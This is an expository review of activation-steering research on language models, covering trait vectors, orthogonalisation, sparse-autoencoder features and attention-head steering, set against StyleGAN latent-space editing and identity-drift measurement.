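In Ministral, the neuroticism vector raised neuroticism most at baseline, by only 0.7 points. After full orthogonalisation its effect on neuroticism was close to zero, and after greedy orthogonalisation it lowered neuroticism by a full point. Yet every version of the vector changed another trait by a point or more. Overlap with the other vectors therefore didn't cause the failure to steer neuroticism.

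With greedy orthogonalisation in Llama, steering conscientiousness up lowered it by 3.0 points, and steering extraversion up lowered it by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute these reversals to the order in which the method processes the vectors, but a more likely cause is QR decomposition, the matrix routine they used, which can return a vector with its sign flipped. Removing overlaps, in any order, cannot reverse a vector, because what is left always has a positive dot product with the original. If a sign flip is the cause, the reversals are weak evidence of how personality traits are entangled.

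Orthogonal vectors also seemed to make the text less fluent. For openness, the fluency rating fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. For extraversion under soft whitening, the corresponding drops were from 4.9 to 3.8 and from 4.3 to 3.6. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the shared part of the vectors helps the model write fluently. This comparison is weaker than the one for side effects because the baseline ratings come from an earlier paper by the same group.

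### Steering several traits at once

Other researchers report gains from vectors that are orthogonal, trained in sequence or applied by rotation. Most of them study whether a model can show several chosen traits at once, but a method can achieve this and still change other traits.

Adding several vectors causes other problems. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of −0.45 between their vectors for a concise and an expert tone, so adding both partly cancels each. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both pushes too far in the direction they share. The vectors for different personality traits also differed in length, by a factor of 2.8 at one layer, and the longest one dominates the sum.

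The ORBIT method finds a small space that contains the directions for all the chosen traits. It rotates the part of each activation inside that space towards a combined target, without changing its length, and leaves the rest alone. It intervenes only at tokens where the activation points away from at least one chosen trait. On three models, ORBIT gave stronger, more balanced control and more coherent text than other training-free methods. The ratings covered only the chosen traits and coherence, not side effects on other traits.

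Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, address the problem that one edit changes the activations that the next edit receives. A vector trained on ordinary activations may no longer point in the right direction after an earlier vector has shifted them. They therefore train the vectors in sequence, each on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths. This makes the vectors much closer to orthogonal without an explicit projection step.

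In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and lower values usually mean more fluent text:

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Vectors trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
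| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |

Training the vectors in sequence produced larger changes than adding independent vectors and damaged the text much less, but perplexity still rose by almost half. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from orthogonality and how much came from training on the activations that the vectors will be added to in use.

### Warmth without sycophancy

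A therapy chatbot should be warm towards patients without being sycophantic, that is, without agreeing with whatever they say. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could separate these two traits. Without steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy lowered these figures to 46% and 26.5%, so the model also lost more than half its warmth. Adding the warmth vector by the ordinary method raised warmth to only 30%, while two orthogonalised versions raised it to 42% and 43%. Sycophancy was 51.5% under all three methods. Even the best result for warmth was still far below the unsteered model's 61.5%.

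Their orthogonalisation leaves the steering vectors unchanged. It writes each activation as a weighted sum of the steering vectors plus a remainder, changes the weights, and puts the activation back together. One version adds a fixed amount α to the weight of a steering vector u. This turns the activation x into x + αu, exactly as ordinary steering does, so any improvement must come from the step size. The other version sets each weight to a chosen value, so one trait's edit can't undo another's and the order of the edits doesn't matter.

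Ogasawara and colleagues also tested traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. For ten combinations of correlated traits, they measured how far they could move one trait while steering the other down or up:

| Method in Llama-2-7B-Chat | Range with the other trait steered down | Range with the other trait steered up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 1.55 | 1.79 |
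| Setting values, without orthogonalisation | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting values, with orthogonalisation | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement came from setting values instead of adding vectors. Orthogonalisation added nothing on average in one condition and about 0.5 in the other. In Qwen3-8B, the full method had a larger range than ordinary addition when the other trait was steered down (0.69 against 0.54), but a smaller range when it was steered up (0.38 against 0.62).

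Warmth and sycophancy stayed linked because removing the overlap between two vectors does not change how each one affects the model. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers warmth even when nobody steers warmth. The training examples may have contributed to the link. Ogasawara and colleagues wrote warm and cold answers with the same content and the same degree of agreement, but hardly any of the training activations fell in the warm, non-sycophantic region. Warm answers also tended to be longer, despite attempts to control length, so the warmth vector may have included length.

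### A small side effect at a cosine of 0.60

Vectors that are far from orthogonal can also have modest side effects. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *PERSONA* that their vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. At strength 2, the nervous vector raised the nervous score from 13.0 to 96.8 on a scale of 100, and the careless score from 2.8 to 18.2. This side effect of 15.4 points was 18% of the intended effect. The careless vector raised the careless score by 93.4 points at the same strength, so a linear model that multiplies this increase by the cosine would predict a side effect of about 56 points for vectors of equal length.

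The 18% figure covers only one trait's effect on one other, and it varies with steering strength. At strength 1, the nervous score rose by 32.6 points and the careless score by 7.7, so the side effect was 24% of the intended one. In a test of another pair, Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, while agreeableness changed by about 5 points per unit of strength. They take this as evidence that the traits are causally independent.

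Bhandari's results for almost the same pair of traits are very different. Nervousness is the high end of neuroticism, and carelessness is the low end of conscientiousness. In Llama, the fully orthogonal neuroticism vector raised neuroticism by 3.25 points and lowered conscientiousness by 2.50, so the side effect was 77% of the intended one. The studies built their vectors differently, and Bhandari's figures combine steering up and steering down, while Feng's compare steering up with no steering. These differences may explain much of the gap, but the angle between the vectors doesn't, since the orthogonal vectors had the larger relative side effect.

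### Is the dot product the right measure of angle?

There is also a theoretical reason to distrust these angles. Park, Choe and Veitch argued in 2024 that the ordinary dot product may be the wrong way to compare concepts inside a language model. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes their work as an attempt to define an inner product (a generalised dot product) that captures meaning.

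In its last step, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. If we multiply every final activation by an invertible matrix A and every token vector by the inverse transpose of A, these dot products stay the same. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the output probabilities are therefore the same for any choice of A. But the angles between activations can change, so the model's behaviour cannot show which angles are right.

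Park and colleagues use the covariance of the token vectors to choose an A that makes unrelated concepts orthogonal. They treat two concepts as unrelated if adding the vector for one doesn't change the probability of the other. They therefore derive the measure of angle from the independence of concepts.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that steering vectors and linear probes transform differently when the coordinates of the activations change. If a matrix A changes the coordinates, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The product v · w stays the same, while the cosine between two steering vectors generally does not. A boundary normal is a set of probe weights, so using it as an editing direction, as InterFaceGAN does, assumes a particular inner product.

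A small example shows how projection can go wrong. Let v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), and let the readout directions be the same two vectors, so that neither edit has a side effect. Now change coordinates by turning every activation (x, y) into (x + y, y):

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing direction | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Readout direction | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

The editing directions are now 45 degrees apart, but there are still no side effects, since (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Projecting the second editing direction out of the first to make them orthogonal gives (0.5, −0.5). Adding this vector still raises attribute 1 by 1, but it also lowers attribute 2 by 0.5, a side effect the original direction didn't have.

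This argument applies directly only to a model's last layer, whereas researchers usually steer in the middle layers. Yao and colleagues show that the vectors that attention blocks compare with each other allow a similar change of coordinates, so angles between them have no fixed meaning. But that change doesn't affect the residual stream, where steering vectors are added, so it does not rule out comparing angles there. A better inner product would not solve the problem of asymmetry, because every inner product gives the same value whichever direction comes first.

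In a linear model, the reliable way to protect attribute 2 is to project its readout direction r_2 out of the edit v_1, because the side effect is v_1 · r_2. But r_2 is hard to find, and a probe can only estimate it.

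## Does it matter which internal space is edited?

Researchers can look for a space in which directions need less correction, instead of correcting each direction. StyleGAN generates an image through a series of internal codes, each computed from the previous one, and edits to the later codes have fewer side effects. Language models have no obvious counterpart to the best of these codes. Researchers have tried editing several substitutes. Some of these edits damage the text less, but few experiments have measured whether they also change fewer unrelated behaviours.

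### StyleGAN's four spaces

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN. Its generator starts every image from the same learned grid of numbers, and the latent code only adjusts what the layers do to that grid. First, a mapping network f turns the random code z into a second code w. Then a separate linear function at each layer turns w into that layer's style parameters:

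w = f(z)

s_l = A_l w + b_l

Here l is the layer, and the generator learns A_l and b_l in training. The style parameters set the strength of the layer's channels. Each channel is a grid that records where in the image a learned pattern occurs.

All layers normally receive the same w, but researchers can also give each layer its own. This makes four spaces, with these sizes in the version of StyleGAN2 that draws images of 1024 by 1024 pixels:

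| Space | Coordinates | Where its codes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | Random draws from a bell curve |
| W | 512 | The mapping network's output for z |
| W+ | 9,216 | 18 separate W codes, one for each layer |
| S | 9,088 | Linear functions of the W codes |

A_l converts every direction in W into a direction in S, but some directions in S have no counterpart in W. A step in W generally changes thousands of style parameters together, while an edit in S can change a single one.

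### Why W is less entangled than Z

Suppose the training photographs include women with short and long hair, but only short-haired men. On a plot of masculinity against hair length, the photographs fill a square with one corner missing. The codes in Z fill a round cloud without gaps, because the designers fixed their distribution in advance. The generator has to reproduce the mix of faces in the photographs, so it can't assign any part of the cloud to long-haired men. Karras and colleagues argue that it must therefore bend the map from codes to faces. As a result, moving along a straight line in Z to lengthen a man's hair may also make his face more feminine.

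W has no fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap where the long-haired men would be, and the map from W to faces can be less curved. Karras and colleagues expect training to favour this because realistic faces should be easier to generate from a code that keeps the factors separate.

The StyleGAN paper measures how well linear boundaries separate 40 attributes in Z, the space of random input vectors, and in W, the space a mapping network produces from Z. A score of 1 means that the side of the boundary always reveals the attribute, and higher scores mean more uncertainty. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z, and StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. With a mapping network added, the traditional generator scored 6.52 in W and 170.29 in Z. Z became far more entangled once the generator no longer worked from it directly, which supports the argument that training favors a less entangled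 space for the generator to work from.

Separability measures how well a code reveals an attribute, not what an edit changes. Shen and colleagues found that an age edit in W still added glasses. Karras and colleagues note that W may also contain regions, even between two ordinary codes, from which the generator produces poor images, and an edit could end in one of them.

### Editing a few layers at a time

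Shen and colleagues also applied their W directions to only some of StyleGAN's 18 layers, which amounts to editing in W+. The table gives the change in the target's score:

| Layers edited | Pose edit | Smile edit | Gender edit | Glasses edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
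| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pose depends mostly on the first two layers, smiling on layers 2 to 5, and age on layers 2 to 7. The last ten layers hardly affect these attributes and mainly control textures such as skin colour. When Karras and colleagues copied style parameters from one face to another, the early layers similarly transferred pose, face shape and glasses, while the late layers transferred the colour scheme.

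Editing only some layers can separate attributes that projection could not separate in W. Edits after layer 3 hardly affect glasses, whereas an age edit applied only to layers 4 and 5 still raises the age score by 0.23. Restricting the age edit to the later layers should therefore make a face older without adding glasses, though with a weaker effect on age.

Layers can specialise in this way partly because each StyleGAN layer rescales every channel to a standard mean and spread before applying its own style parameters. One layer's parameters therefore affect only one processing step before the next layer's replace them.

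### Single channels in S

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied the individual coordinates of StyleGAN2's spaces. They generated 500,000 faces, used classifiers to score them for various attributes, and kept the 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal. For each attribute, they trained a model to predict the attribute from a face's coordinates. The training data were the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest. They then calculated three measures, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate captures at most one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

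| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In a separate test with a different set of images, S scored 0.63 for disentanglement and W+ scored 0.54.

The first two scores only measure individual coordinates. The bell curve in Z is the same in every direction, so there is no reason for attributes to line up with its coordinates. A low score for Z therefore doesn't rule out good directions that combine several coordinates. In S, each coordinate controls a separate part of the network.

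To see what single channels do, Wu and colleagues calculated which pixels respond most to each one and compared those pixels with maps of the hair, mouth and other regions in 1,000 images. Of the 6,048 style parameters that act on channels, 1,871 consistently affected one region, most often the clothes or the hair. For example, separate channels controlled whether the ear was visible, its shape, and whether it had an earring.

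Finding the channel for a chosen attribute takes only 10 to 30 examples, while Shen and colleagues used 10,000 faces on each side of a boundary. The method averages the examples' style parameters and looks for channels where this average differs most from the average for all faces, relative to the spread among the examples. Wu and colleagues tested it on sideburns, smiles and grey hair. With 20 examples and a search limited to the relevant region, the top five channels included a correct one more than 92% of the time.

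"StyleSpace Analysis" reports single-channel controls for 16 of 26 attributes, although the earring channel was still entangled with gender. The other ten attributes included "chubby", "high cheekbones" and "young". Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had their own channel, and looking young depends on all of them, so no single channel could control it. Broad behaviours such as warmth may also combine several features. If so, even a perfectly disentangled space would have no single coordinate for them.

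### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues also needed a fair way to compare the side effects of different methods, since a weak edit has small side effects simply because it does little. Their measure, Attribute Dependency, first fixes the size of the intended change. For each image, they search for the strength that changes the target's classifier score by a set amount, and then measure the other attributes:

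mean-AD = E[ (1/k) Σ_{i≠t} Δl_i / σ(l_i) ]

Here t is the target, k is the number of other attributes, and E is the average over images. Δl_i is the size of the change in the classifier's raw score for attribute i, and σ(l_i) is the usual spread of that score among generated faces. Mean-AD is the average size of the side effects in one row of the cross-effect matrix, with the diagonal entry held constant. A second version, max-AD, uses the largest side effect instead of the average.

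"StyleSpace Analysis" compared its single-channel edits with edits along InterFaceGAN's directions and GANSpace's, which come from the main axes of variation in the generator's codes. The comparison covered gender, grey hair and lipstick, the attributes for which all three methods had a direction. Single-channel edits had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every strength tested. They also had lower max-AD and changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick edit lightened the whole face.

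This is good evidence that the choice of space matters, though it covers only three attributes, all among those that have their own channel. The classifiers are also entangled. The lipstick classifier can fail to recognise lipstick on a man, so Wu and colleagues use changes in the score instead of its value.

The extra freedom of S is a disadvantage when editing real photographs. When Wu and colleagues searched for the code that best reproduces a photograph, S gave the closest match and W the loosest, but later edits looked most natural in W and least natural in S. Because S has thousands of independent coordinates, the search can find a combination that reproduces the photograph but that the mapping network would never produce. Wu and colleagues largely solved this by training an encoder to supply a plausible starting code, then refining that code for only 50 steps.

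### Superposition

The closest thing to a StyleGAN channel in a language model is a single neuron or a single coordinate of an activation. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) summarises as the hypothesis that models pack the directions for concepts densely and not fully at right angles. A model must do this to represent more features than it has dimensions.

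A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64. This overlap causes little interference when only a few features are active and their values are small. But steering 64 units along one feature also moves the activation about one unit along each of the others, and there may be tens of thousands of them.

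Even so, steering single coordinates can work. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered one attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, while Llama-2-7B-Chat answered yes-or-no questions. Without steering, the model's accuracy was 70.5%. Two existing methods that change all 128 of the head's coordinates raised it to 71.6% and 73.7%, and changing only coordinate 84 raised it to 74.5%. That coordinate was the best of about 32 tested, so its lead over the better method may be partly luck. In the example given, changing it made "yes" more likely on a question whose answer was yes. If it does this on every question, it has the same fault as Yuan and Vlachos's vector, which simply made the model report contradictions. The experiment measured accuracy but not side effects, so it cannot settle this.

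### Sparse features and AxBench

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation as a sum of learned directions d_k:

x̂ = b + Σ_k z_k d_k

Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, which is the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty for each non-zero number in z. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept, called a feature. People steer with a feature by adding a multiple of d_k to the activation or by fixing z_k at a high value. StyleGAN's channels are parts of the generator, but these features come from a separate network, and another training run on the same data can produce different ones.

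Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared sparse features with other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steering score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. Here 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

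| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to steer and detect | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Steering with sparse features worked less well than steering with a plain difference of means, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than either. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, which is further evidence that the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that produces it. Choosing sparse features by how well they detect the concept also improved detection but not steering.

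The layer also mattered. In the smaller model, the difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. In the larger one, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well with every method.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had used the wrong features. People usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, but some features mainly detect patterns in the input and have little effect on the output. In one example, a feature that responded to the word "primary" had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Steering with a hair feature from a later layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

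Arad and colleagues find the second kind by amplifying a feature while the model reads a neutral phrase and checking whether the words associated with the feature become more probable. Features that score high on this measure, the output score, are mostly in the last third of the network and rarely score high as input detectors. In Gemma-2-9B, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench result for sparse features from the originally reported 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31.

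The filter accounts for only part of this gain, since Arad and colleagues obtained 0.293 and 0.387 in their own runs without it. Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the 0.546 is an average over only the features that passed, while the difference of means was tested on all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, blame the labels instead. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, the steering scores came close to those AxBench had reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but stayed below those for prompting. Removing the output score from their selection made little difference, which suggests that good labels can provide much of the same benefit.

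Other researchers have kept improving how features are chosen for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by how they change the model's confidence in its next token gives better steering than selecting them by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) points out that an autoencoder may split one concept among several similar features, so picking the top scorers can leave out useful parts of it.

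### Do sparse features have fewer side effects?

AxBench and the replies to it measure the target concept and the quality of the text, so they would miss side effects such as more sycophantic answers. Studies that look for changes in other features do find them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes steering a single feature as rarely clean. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) attributes this to crowding. Where many decoder directions lie close together, steering along one also activates its neighbours. Crowded features needed less steering strength to change whether the model refused a request, because their neighbours contributed to the effect.

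Sparsity itself seems to help. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares two autoencoders that differ only in the training penalty. One penalty pushes most numbers to exactly zero, and the other keeps them small. Both versions reached the target about equally well in three models, but the one without sparsity caused up to 4.9 times as much movement relative to untargeted classes. The paper measures this movement as distances inside the network, not as changes in the text, and the comparison does not include an ordinary difference-of-means vector. *Right Token, Right Time* (November 2026) still presents the claim that sparse features are less entangled than such vectors as an expectation, not a finding.

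### Attention heads that carry style

Researchers can also steer at the parts of the network where a behaviour arises, since most parts are unsuitable. According to *IDEEA* (2026), probes on many attention heads can't detect whether a concept is present, and steering those heads degrades the model without producing the behaviour.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the useful attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. They calculated a difference-of-means vector for each trait at many points in the network. In the residual stream, this vector turned sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then kept its direction. They then took the dot product of each head's contribution in that layer with the layer's total vector. In each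 model, the same three heads stood out for all six traits. Setting the outputs of such heads to zero in Qwen made the model express the traits much less, while its coherence and factual knowledge stayed about the same.

Izawa and colleagues then compared steering at these heads with steering elsewhere. Another language model rated trait and coherence from 0 to 100, and they calculated the average trait score that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the results were:

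| Where the vector is added | Average humour score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, after the MLP block | 17.8 |
| Residual stream, after the attention block | 29.6 |
| Output of the whole attention block | 28.9 |
| The three style heads | 60.7 |

The style heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama all involved increasing a harmful trait. For hallucination, steering the residual stream after the attention block scored 56.3, and steering the heads scored 38.5. The heads may also be harder to isolate in bigger models, since Izawa and colleagues found them spread over several layers in two larger ones.

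Steering at the right heads therefore reduces the general loss of quality, at least for harmless traits. The experiment doesn't show that it reduces entanglement, because nobody scored whether the humour vector also made the model more passionate or more sycophantic. These heads may be poorly suited to keeping such traits apart, because the same three heads carry all of them.

Steering in a finer space made text more coherent in these studies, but they do not show that it also changes other attributes less for the same change in the target, as Wu and colleagues found in StyleGAN. A direct test would steer a trait to the same score through the residual stream, the style heads and sparse features in turn, and score every other trait each time. There is some reason to expect a smaller benefit in language models than in StyleGAN, because a vector added at an attention head enters the residual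 stream, where every later layer can respond to it, whereas StyleGAN replaces a layer's style parameters at the next layer.

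## What is identity drift, and do steered language models show it?

Identity drift in an edited image is the loss of the features that made the subject the same individual, and face-recognition networks can measure it. Steered language models show similar losses when their answers go off topic, become incoherent, or sound like a different character. Researchers measure these losses separately and have not agreed on a measure that combines them.

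### Measuring identity in faces

Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each face into 256 numbers, called features. They compared the features before and after an edit and calculated the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine between them. Higher numbers mean that the two faces look less like the same person:

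| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, in Z | StyleGAN, in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Smile edits changed identity least in every space. Gender edits changed it most, except in W, where pose edits did. Shen and colleagues conclude that W preserves identity best, but the edits varied in strength. The evidence is good for age, because the edit in W raised the age score slightly more than the one in PGGAN (0.54 against 0.50) and caused about half the drift. It is weaker for gender, because the edit in W raised the gender score less (0.45 against 0.59), so the smaller drift may reflect a smaller edit.

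Editing fewer layers helped with age but not with gender. Editing age on only StyleGAN's layers 4 and 5 produced 43% of the age change and 32% of the identity drift that editing all layers did. Editing gender on only layers 2 and 3 produced nearly the full gender change, but the drift was 0.37, almost as high as when all layers were edited.

These numbers are hard to compare across studies. In *Conceptual and Hierarchical Latent Space Decomposition for Face Editing*, Ozkan, Ozay and Robinson tested InterFaceGAN's pose edits with a different recognition network and different faces, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.940, a distance of only 0.06. In the same study, InterFaceGAN scored 0.895 when pose, lighting and expression all changed at once. Their own method, which calculates a separate change to each face's code instead of adding a fixed direction, scored 0.963.

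### Should drift be zero?

Turning a person's head doesn't change who they are, so a perfect recognition network would find no identity drift after a perfect pose edit. Real networks have trouble with large changes of pose, as Shen and colleagues point out, and glasses can also make a face harder to recognize. Some of the drift measured for pose and glasses edits is therefore probably the network's error.

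Age and gender raise a different problem, because some of the features that convey them also help people recognise a face. The shape of the jaw and brow, for example, affects whether a face looks male or female. An edit that changed none of the features a recognition network uses would probably not change apparent gender either, so for attributes like these, zero drift would be a sign that the edit had failed.

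A fairer standard would be the distance between real photographs of one person, for example smiling and not smiling, or at 30 and at 60. If a smile edit causes more drift than a real smile, it has also changed something else. This comparison would work for smiling, pose, glasses and age, but there are few suitable pairs for gender.

### Why drift grows with strength

In PGGAN, Shen and colleagues' gender edits kept the person recognisable near the boundary between male and female faces but not far from it. They call this the distance effect. One reason for it is that the edited code is z' = z + αn, so as α grows, the direction n makes up more of the new code and the original code z makes up less. Shen and colleagues created the extreme case by using n itself as the code. That code contains nothing of z, so every face edited this far would become the same face.

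Cosine distance also grows faster than the steering strength α. If a small edit turns the feature vector by an angle θ proportional to α, the distance 1 − cos θ is roughly θ²/2, so doubling α quadruples it. An edit with a drift of 0.05 would drift by about 0.20 at twice the strength. The angle only doubles, so the faster growth is partly due to measuring drift with cosine distance.

Strong edits also push codes outside the normal range, because almost no normal code lies more than 5 units from a boundary. A code's distance from a boundary is n · z. Since n has length 1 and the coordinates of z are independent with variance 1, this distance follows a standard bell curve in any number of dimensions, so 5 units is 5 standard deviations.

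An edited code can be very unusual along n and still have a normal length. A random code of 512 numbers has a length of about √512, or 22.6. Moving it 5 units at right angles to itself increases the length to √(512 + 25), or 23.2, and the lengths of random codes commonly vary by that much.

Blending two codes does change the length. In White's example it fell from 10 to 7, because averaging two independent codes halves the variance of each coordinate and so divides the length by √2. That is more than four standard deviations below normal. White replaced the straight path with an arc:

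code at μ = [sin((1 − μ)θ) / sin θ] z₁ + [sin(μθ) / sin θ] z₂

Here θ is the angle between the two codes, and μ runs from 0 to 1. If the codes are at right angles, the midpoint is 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂, which again has length 10. The weak images in the middle of the path disappeared. An arc suits this task because it joins two normal codes. An edit along n starts from a normal code but may not end at one, even if the code's length stays the same.

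The training data limit how far an edit can go. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), Jahanian, Chai and Isola studied edits such as zooming, shifting and recolouring in BigGAN, which generates 1,000 categories of image. They applied each change to generated pictures with ordinary image processing, then searched for the latent direction that best reproduced it. Past a certain strength, the images either stopped changing or became unrealistic. For example, a Persian cat grew only to a certain size. Stronger edits also made different images from the same category more alike, so they lost some of their individual features.

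Edits could change images more in categories whose training photographs varied more. Across 100 categories, the correlation between how much the photographs varied and how much an edit could change the image ranged from 0.28 for horizontal shifts to 0.59 for brightness. One direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the photographs. Jahanian and colleagues made larger edits possible in a small generator of handwritten digits by adding transformed images to its training data. Training the generator and the direction together allowed even larger edits. Neither method worked on a more complex set of images.

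### Editing real photographs

A real photograph can lose some of its identity before the edit begins, because a GAN can edit only what it can generate. Shen and colleagues found that searching for a code that reproduces the photograph preserved identity better than using an encoder, but the search took about three minutes per image, while the encoder took less than a tenth of a second.

Wu and colleagues compared S with W and found that the code that reproduces an image most closely is often the hardest to edit. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a car generated from a code in W. Tov and colleagues found a second code, outside W, that produced nearly the same picture, and applied the same edits to both codes. The car from W kept its shape, but the other one came out warped.

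Tov and colleagues identify two ways in which a code can leave W. Its parts for different layers can differ from one another, or a part can take values that StyleGAN's mapping network would not produce. Their encoder, called e4e, limits both. It outputs one code w and a set of offsets:

(w, w + Δ₁, ..., w + Δ_{N−1})

N is the number of layers that receive a code. Training starts with a single shared code and gradually lets the offsets grow. A discriminator also pushes each part towards the codes that the mapping network produces. The result reproduces the photograph slightly less accurately but gives better edits. Pivotal tuning, another method from 2021, keeps the code in a region that is easy to edit and adjusts the generator until it reproduces the photograph. Ozkan and colleagues used it for their tests on real faces.

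Ordinary activation steering avoids this trade-off because the language model computes the starting activation from the prompt. The trade-off does arise when researchers replace an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found that doing this throughout a text raised the prediction loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.20, before any steering. Adding a feature's direction to the original activation avoids this increase.

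### What could count as identity in a language model?

A language model has no face, but people who steer it usually want several things to stay the same:

| What should stay the same | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| The topic | Another model rates how relevant the answer is |
| Coherence | Another model rates the text, or researchers calculate its perplexity |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects |
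| The assistant's character | Researchers ask the model who it is, or compare its activations with those of the usual assistant |

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured coherence and relevance for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4.1 to rate the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

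These averages probably overstate the loss in practical use. Bas and Novak averaged the ratings over all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at high strengths, while the steered behaviour usually peaked at low or moderate ones. A sensible user would stop near the peak, so the ratings there would be more useful than the average.

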